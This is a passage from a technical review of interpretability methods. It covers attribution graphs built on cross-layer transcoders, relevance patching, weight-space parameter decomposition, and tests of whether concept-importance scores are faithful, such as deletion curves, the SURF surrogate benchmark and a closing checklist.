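Two scores measure how much an attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For example, if a path has three steps and each node gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

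*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited one fact in a model's weights but left the CLT unchanged. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The paper attributes this difference to error nodes absorbing what the CLT could no longer represent. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighboring facts. Training the CLT further on general text did not restore the replacement score, so an old CLT can be unreliable after even a small update to the model.

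*CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces an open-source library, reports that its cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B had replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, and explained about 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. For one prompt in the original work, a CLT and a set of single-layer transcoders had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The cross-layer design thus reduced the influence of errors along the whole path much more than the difference in completeness would suggest.

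### Testing the graphs on the original network

None of these scores shows whether the CLT uses the same mechanism as the network. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activation, inserted the resulting MLP outputs into the original model over a range of layers, let the later layers run with attention still frozen, and measured the effects.

One experiment removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at predicting which effects would be large. The comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graphs predicted the direction of each effect.

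Another experiment applied the same change to the local replacement and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of features than for nearby features.

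The results were often convincing for specific mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the tens digit the same, which supports the idea that the paths are separate. The exact answer was less predictable. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from the same reasoning.

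These tests are also more lenient than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. Only the effects further along are therefore a real test of the graph. The researchers usually changed groups of features together and chose the layer range with the strongest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough.

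### Critics and defenders of replacement models

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph directly explains the substitute, and explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful to it. It adds that matching outputs alone cannot establish this faithfulness. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects on practical grounds that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to work out how to edit the weights to get a desired change, or to predict how the network will behave on a different kind of input.

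*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives evidence that training can also favor the wrong mechanism. It attributes the failure in its toy model partly to the penalty on active features. Suppose a network computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it in the next. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one early feature to produce both layers' outputs, with no active feature in the second layer. This lowers the penalty but hides the intermediate step. The paper also reports cases in real language models where CLTs and single-layer transcoders implied sharply different circuits for the same behavior, but it describes this evidence as preliminary.

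Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely matched single neurons in the original MLP. In the later layers of Gemma 3 models, these features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The remaining features varied more when training started from a different random state. They also failed to match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. This matters because an edge in an attribution graph is a prediction about such a response. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) mentions penalising differences between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's during training as a possible remedy.

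But transcoder features can represent specific concepts that no single neuron does, even if transcoders give less reliable estimates of how the network uses those concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a transcoder feature or neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoders and for almost none with neurons.

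The best defense of replacement models is that researchers can test their predictions on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* grants this point, noting that the production model itself answered "Sacramento" when researchers manipulated the features. A replacement model with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original. Anthropic, which developed the method, also makes limited claims for it. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

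According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work. Replication shows that other teams can apply the method, but two teams could train similar transcoders with the same flaw. An edge weight is therefore a good reason to run an intervention, but without that intervention it is weak evidence of how much a feature matters to the original network.

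### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) estimates effects without replacing any part of the network. It modifies attribution patching by using coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation in place of the gradient. A component's score is the change in its activation between two inputs, multiplied by these coefficients. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

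The main rules for transformers hold part of each nonlinear calculation constant:

- For normalisation layers, RelP treats the denominator as a constant, as attribution graphs do.
- For activation functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x, RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- For units that multiply two quantities, RelP gives each quantity half the credit. With the toy head that multiplies 3 by 2, this gives scores of 3 and 3, while gradient-times-input gives 6 and 6.
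- For linear layers, RelP uses the basic rule.

These rules are still approximations. For example, SiLU at x = 2 has a factor of 0.88, an output of 1.76 and a slope of 1.09. Lowering x to 0 reduces the output by 1.76, which is exactly what RelP gives, while the slope gives 2.18. But lowering x only to 1 reduces the output by 1.03, and the slope's estimate of 1.09 is closer than RelP's 0.88. We therefore need tests on real networks to tell whether RelP improves on the gradient.

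Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with full activation patching on eight models. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere, one gives an object to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Each cell below gives attribution patching's correlation with activation patching, then RelP's, both rounded to two decimals.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
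|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models, RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gain was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching was almost uncorrelated with the real effects. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. They were much higher on the smaller Qwen2 model with the same rules, so the approximation may get worse with size, although two models are too few to show a trend.

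The experiment covers one task and scores whole components, not individual features. Correlation ignores scale, so scores that were all double the true effects would correlate equally well. A user who needs the actual size of an effect still has to patch the most important components directly.

A further experiment applied RelP to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits preserved about as much of the model's behavior as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and required less computation. RelP improves the estimate of a feature's effect but cannot recover what the autoencoder missed, so removing the residual-stream errors again severely damaged performance.

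Researchers can avoid the autoencoder by scoring neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neuron circuits that were, in some settings, as sparse and faithful as those built from learned features. They used RelP to build their own neuron graphs, including one for Gemma 3 27B that contained interpretable features related to distress. Gemma 3 27B is the largest model among these uses of RelP, but they did not report a correlation with activation patching for it.

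### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition looks for concepts in a network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, one should look for them there. The aim is to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few components needed for any given input.

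*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for a given input. Training then keeps only the components with the highest estimates active. The paper acknowledges that these estimates are not always accurate and suggests that integrated gradients may eventually be necessary. APD splits the network's original weights but still relies on gradients to score the resulting components. Each component is also as large as the whole network, which makes the method computationally demanding.

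Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a subcomponent, responds to one direction v of the layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction u to its output. A trained function predicts how important each subcomponent is for a given input. SPD then removes random amounts of those predicted to be unimportant and penalises any change in the output. The 2025 experiments used models only slightly larger than those APD could handle.

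Random removal matters because subcomponents can cancel each other. Suppose two of them add 5 and −5 to an output. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the output by 5. Removing an independent random fraction of each changes the output by about 1.7 on average. With many subcomponents, these changes can partly cancel, so random tests may miss the worst combinations.

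Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, searches for the combination of removals that most damages the model's output. It also adds a term for any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights, much as the error term ε completes a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier work had applied stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to a single layer of GPT-2 Small, but not to a whole language model.

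Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD achieves a better trade-off than transcoders between reconstruction and the number of active parts, with similar interpretability. VPD also splits attention layers, which attribution graphs leave frozen, and finds subcomponents that span several attention heads. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights involved in predicting emotions by hand and changed the model's behavior predictably. This link to the weights is VPD's main advantage over transcoders, whose features have no corresponding weights to edit.

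These comparisons come from the method's developers and cover one small model. Qwen-3 14B, for which researchers have already computed attribution graphs, has about 200 times as many parameters. VPD's importance values also come from a trained function, even though the subcomponents and the added term sum exactly to the original weights. Anyone who reports such a value as a mechanism's importance should first check it by removing that subcomponent and rerunning the network.

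## Testing whether an importance score is faithful

Removing part of a network and rerunning it is also the most common check on a concept score. If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring concepts first should make the output fall fastest. Another check leaves the input unchanged and tests whether the scores are enough to reproduce the network's output. Either check can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

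### Where to delete and what to put there

Deletion tests, such as those for MCD, CRAFT and FaCT, come from work on pixel heatmaps, where researchers call the procedure pixel flipping. The test produces a curve of outputs. According to the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), this curve can describe one input or an average over a dataset.

With concepts, the experimenter also has to decide where to make the deletion, what to put in the gap, and which output to record. Kumar and Ahuja show that the developers of different methods made these choices differently:

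| Test | Place of deletion | Replacement | Output recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Image | Grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Image | Inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Image | Mask | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Image | Grey | Number of classes with a large loss of accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept coefficients | Zero | Logit |

A steeper published curve may therefore come from an easier test. CDISCO, from *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition* (Graziani, Nguyen et al., 2023), is an example. It applies singular value decomposition to a layer's activations to get orthogonal concept directions. It scores each direction by gradient-times-input, which equals the direction's contribution when the head is linear, and averages the scores over many images. It then compares a class's averages with those of other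 classes and keeps the top few directions.

Graziani and colleagues tested the ranking on an Inception-V3 network by hiding the pixels where a concept's map exceeded its 80th percentile. By their criterion, hiding the top concept degraded performance on about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and hiding the top five degraded it on 962. But if they set the percentile separately for each image, hiding one concept removes a fifth of the image and hiding five could remove all of it, so almost any ranking would look good. Hiding random regions of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the ranking.

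### The baseline problem

The replacement should remove the concept completely and leave the other concepts intact. Kumar and Ahuja point out that common choices, such as zero, guarantee neither. Even replacements that do both can give different rankings.

Suppose that in the toy classifier, typical images contain 2.5 units of concept A and 0.5 of concept B, and the image to be explained contains 3 units of A and 2 of B. Setting A to zero lowers the logit by 6, and setting B to zero lowers it by 2, so A ranks first. Setting each concept to its typical amount instead lowers the logit by 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the image with one that lacks the concept, and the second with one that has a typical amount of it.

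A more careful option is to average the output over the values the deleted concept could realistically take, given the rest of the input. Kumar and Ahuja consider this more accurate but note that it takes a lot of computation in high dimensions.

### The off-distribution problem

Deletion can also produce an input unlike any the network was trained on, and the network's output may then have little to do with its normal behavior. For example, suppose the head computes 2a + b − 10·max(0, b − a), and a is never smaller than b in real images. The last term is then zero for every real image, and the output for a = 3 and b = 2 is 8. Deleting A leaves a = 0 and b = 2, which makes the last term −20, and the output drops by 26 to −18. But on real images A affects the output only through 2a, which contributes 6 here.

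Experiments with pixels show the same problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) says that removing pixels lowers an output both because the pixels carried information and because the scattered holes make the image unrealistic. Its control experiment selects a set of pixels with a heatmap method, then masks pixels at random within that set. Comparing this with masking in the heatmap's order tests the order while keeping the deletions in the same region.

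The choice of deletion test can change scores considerably. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports that one heatmap method scored 0.411 for a ResNet-50 on one deletion test and 0.256 on another, where lower is better. The improvement from modifying the method also depended on the test, at 14% on the first and 25% on the second.

Some researchers also delete the features from the training images and retrain the network, so that it learns to handle images with missing features. But *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that the retrained network is no longer the one that needs explaining. Unrealistic inputs are a problem for audits as well. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features from an explanation method by changing how the model behaved on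 such inputs.

For these reasons, Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their experiments, including tests that delete concepts or weights. Their position seems too strong for a linear head, where removing a concept changes the logit by exactly its contribution, however unrealistic the remaining activation is. The off-distribution objection is strongest for deletions in the image and at layers followed by nonlinear operations.

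### Reading the curve

Researchers usually reduce the curve to a single number, but in different ways. For deletion, Fel and colleagues use the area under the output curve, where lower is better, while *FACE* (2025) uses the area over the accuracy curve, where higher is better. For insertion, Fel and colleagues write that they add concepts back in increasing order of importance, yet they count a higher curve as better. That makes sense only if the most important concepts go in first, as in *FACE*.

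The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so scores of 6 and 2 give the same result as scores of 100 and 99.

A steep initial drop can also be misleading. In a comparison in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, but the decline then stalled. The review connects this with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network fail. A few deletions may break a prediction without removing most of the evidence for it.

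A random control makes the curve easier to interpret by separating the effect of the ranking from the damage that removing any supporting concepts would cause. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes such a control for a network that predicts through concepts. Removing the three concepts with the largest contributions left an accuracy of 12.87%, while removing three random concepts with positive contributions left 47.80%. Keeping only the top three gave 79.16%, compared with 54.91% for three random ones. These gaps of 35 and 24 percentage points are evidence for the ranking.

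### SURF: a weighted sum as the test

Kumar and Ahuja propose a test without deletion, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). They set three requirements for any test that uses a surrogate:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation that a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores.
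- The test should measure errors on all outputs, because an explanation can match the predicted class and still get the others wrong.

They argue that the tests used for ICE and ConceptSHAP meet none of these requirements. Both tests feed a rebuilt activation to the original head. Neither test uses the importance scores, so wrong scores would not affect the result.

SURF predicts the logit of class i with a plain weighted sum:

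ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁pᵢ₁ + … + αᵢₖpᵢₖ,

where pᵢⱼ is the amount of the class's j-th concept in the activation and αᵢⱼ is that concept's importance. Kumar and Ahuja add the head's bias afterwards. The surrogate has no trainable parameters, and the test compares its outputs with the network's in two ways:

- SURF-MAE is the average of |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| over all inputs and classes, where yᵢ is the network's logit.
- SURF-EMD is the average over inputs of ½ · (|q₁ − q̂₁| + |q₂ − q̂₂| + …), where the q's are the network's class probabilities and the q̂'s are the surrogate's. It gives the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes, from 0 to 1.

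Suppose the toy network again has a second class with weights (2, 0, 0), so its logits are 7 and 6. A surrogate with the correct weights for A and B but no residual returns 8 and 6. SURF-MAE is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The first class's probability is 0.73 in the network and 0.88 in the surrogate, so SURF-EMD is 0.15.

The two metrics detect different errors. If the surrogate returned logits of 12 and 11, SURF-MAE would be 5, but the probabilities would be exactly right because softmax depends only on differences between logits. However, SURF-MAE is hard to compare between networks because their logits differ in scale.

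### The randomisation check

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of most explanations, so Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF on explanations whose quality ranking they already knew. They used a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of 101 object classes.

The perfect explanation has one concept per class. Each concept points in the direction of its class's weight vector and has that vector's length as its importance, so the weighted sum reproduces the head exactly. The second explanation keeps these directions but draws the importances at random from 0 to 1. The third also uses random directions. A good test should give the perfect explanation the best result and the fully random one the worst.

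Each cell below gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class (top-1 agreement), followed by the probability error, SURF-EMD. The numbers are averages over ten random seeds.

| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's test | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
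| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's test still gives perfect fidelity when the importances are random, because it never uses them. It can evaluate concepts but not importance scores.

ConceptSHAP's trained surrogate does far better with meaningless concepts than with the perfect explanation. A flexible enough mapping can therefore recover the network's choice of class from random directions. In that case the average error in the logits was about 168, so the surrogate matched the network's choices without matching its outputs.

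The poor result on the perfect explanation may be due more to training than to the surrogate's limits. A suitable mapping multiplies the concept score by a fixed vector whose dot product with each class's weights equals the length of those weights. Such a vector generally exists with 2,048 activation entries and 101 classes, but training did not find an equivalent solution. According to the supplement to their paper, Kumar and Ahuja started the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.1. This is 100 times the usual default and may have contributed to the poor result.

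SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but its probability error is nearly the same for the correct directions with random importances (0.862) as for random directions (0.883). The logit error separates them better (2.70 versus 3.17).

The check is also easy for SURF to pass because Kumar and Ahuja built the perfect explanation from the linear formula that SURF uses. Each class has only one concept, so random importances change the scale of whole classes but cannot put a class's concepts in the wrong order. A harder check would give each class several concepts and shuffle their importances.

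### The benchmark with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods on the same ResNet-50. Each method used five concepts per class, found on training images, and was tested on separate images. The results are errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
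| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

Four methods that each agreed with the network's top choice on about 99% of images had probability errors ranging from 0.195 to 0.628, so top-1 agreement is a weak check.

The ranking does not follow the division between approximating a network and using its own parameters. MCD takes its importances directly from the class weights, but Kumar and Ahuja set its unreadable residual to zero, as they did for HU-MCD. With the residual included, MCD's error would be zero, so its error of 0.426 comes entirely from what its named concepts do not capture. The sparse autoencoder also discards its residual, but its reconstruction kept more of the information needed for the outputs.

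One likely reason is that the sparse autoencoder was trained on all classes together. ICE, CRAFT, MCD and HU-MCD find each class's concepts using only images of that class. SURF uses those concepts to predict the class's logit on images of every other class, where the concepts reconstruct the activation badly. Kumar and Ahuja see this mismatch as a main cause of the errors. Only one of the 101 logits for each image belongs to the predicted class, so the logit error mostly measures how well a method explains the classes that the network did not predict. This matters more to someone who wants to know why the network predicted one class over another than to someone who wants to know what supported the prediction.

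"Five concepts" also means different things for different methods. Each MCD concept is a subspace with many directions. The sparse autoencoder has 505 features shared by all classes, of which five can be active at a time. If every feature has an importance for every class, there are about 51,000 importances, compared with 505 for a method with five single directions per class.

Results on other networks were less consistent. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error on an InceptionV3 (0.226) and a VGG11 (0.567). On the VGG11, ICE had a lower probability error than MCD (0.616 against 0.738) but a higher logit error. On a MobileNetV2 that predicts facial attributes, MCD had the lowest logit error, at 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder.

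As concepts were added, MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests a natural number of concepts to use. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one metric.

### Testing the benchmark itself

SURF treats every importance score as a weight to multiply by the amount of a concept, although some scores were not designed for this use. The table shows the weighted sum for the toy activation, where A and B have coefficients of 3 and 2 and the true logit is 7.

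| Importance scores | A and B | Weighted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's concept weights | 2, 1 | 8 | 1 |
| TCAV scores | 1, 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Sobol indices | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Contributions | 6, 2 | 22 | 15 |

The concepts are the same in every row, and each of the four scores is correct by its own definition. Contributions do worst because they already include the coefficients, so the weighted sum multiplies by the coefficients twice. CDISCO's importances are average contributions, so its last place may partly reflect the same double counting if Kumar and Ahuja followed the published formula when they reimplemented this step. ConceptSHAP values are shares of an accuracy score, so they are not weights on a logit either.

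CRAFT's results suggest that scale matters in practice. Its logit and probability errors on this network, 3.19 and 0.878, are almost the same as those of the fully random explanation, 3.17 and 0.883. Yet CRAFT's weighted sums agreed with the network's choice of class on 90.6% of images, compared with only 1.3% for the random explanation. CRAFT's sums therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but their scale is probably far too small, which is consistent with Sobol indices not measuring absolute size. Rescaling the sums before the comparison would show how much of the error is due to scale.

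One reply, based on Kumar and Ahuja's first requirement, is that a reader cannot work out the logits from only the concepts' amounts and Sobol indices, so the explanation leaves out something the reader may need. This is a reasonable criticism of CRAFT as a full account of a prediction, but it is not evidence that Sobol indices pick out the wrong concepts as influential.

An explanation with a low SURF error can still be wrong or explain little. The trained surrogate (5/3)a + b from the earlier example would have a SURF error of zero on its data, even though its weight for A is wrong. The perfect explanation in the randomisation check also has no error, but its only concept for each class is the class's own weight vector, which explains little. Kumar and Ahuja recommend using SURF and separately assessing whether people can understand the concepts. Kůr and colleagues cite a related finding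 from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders in language models, where better scores on indirect measures did not always mean better results on practical tests.

SURF also covers only the last layer, because a weighted sum cannot represent the nonlinear operations that follow earlier layers. Correct scores are harder to find at those layers, but Kumar and Ahuja leave extending SURF to them for future work. At the last layer, with a linear head, anyone who has the weights can already calculate each concept's contribution exactly, so SURF is most useful for measuring how much the concepts miss.

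### A checklist

Four checks cover most of the problems above.

1. **Randomise the importances.** Shuffle the scores among the concepts of one class, leave the concepts unchanged, and repeat the test. If the result stays the same, the test does not evaluate the scores. A further check is to randomise the network's weights and run the whole explanation method again, as Fel and colleagues did for CRAFT.
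2. **Report the residual's share.** For each input, divide the absolute contribution of the residual by the sum of all absolute contributions. In the toy example this is 1/(6 + 2 + 1), or about 11%. With a nonlinear head, report the gap between the outputs for the original activation and for the reconstruction.
3. **Compare scores on one fixed concept set.** The benchmark of Kumar and Ahuja changes the concepts and the scores together, so it cannot show which of them caused an error. The deletion test for FaCT avoided this by ranking the same concepts with each score. The scores also need the same units if the test uses their sizes, and the comparison should include a random ranking.
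4. **Intervene on the original network.** Change the amount of one concept, keep the residual in place, and compare the change in output with the change that the score predicts. If A falls from 3 to 2 in the toy example, the logit falls by 2, while the trained surrogate predicts a fall of about 1.67. Changes within the range found in real inputs carry less risk of unnatural behavior than full deletion, though an unusual combination of concepts can still cause it.
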